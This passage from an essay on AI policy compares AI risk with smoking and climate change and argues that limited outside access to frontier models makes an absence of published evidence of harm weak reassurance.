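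AI also differs from smoking in who is at risk. Smoking does most of its damage to smokers, who could decide to quit once they knew the danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society, which makes it more like climate change. A warning to customers does little to protect a hospital or government agency that never bought the product but is hacked by someone using it. AI also brings large benefits that cigarettes did not, as Abdalla and Abdalla concede about technology companies in general. Those benefits give an honest company a better reason than tobacco companies had to keep selling while researchers study the risks.

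The greatest difference may be who can do the research. Doll and Hill needed hospital patients and a questionnaire, and no cigarette company could stop them. Anyone could study the climate by measuring temperatures and sampling the air. Outsiders who want to examine the most capable AI models usually need the developer's permission, and they can't study an unreleased model without it. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often prohibited independent safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection to do it. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have more access, but on terms those companies set. A lack of published evidence against an AI model is therefore less reassuring than a lack of published evidence against cigarettes would have been in 1950.
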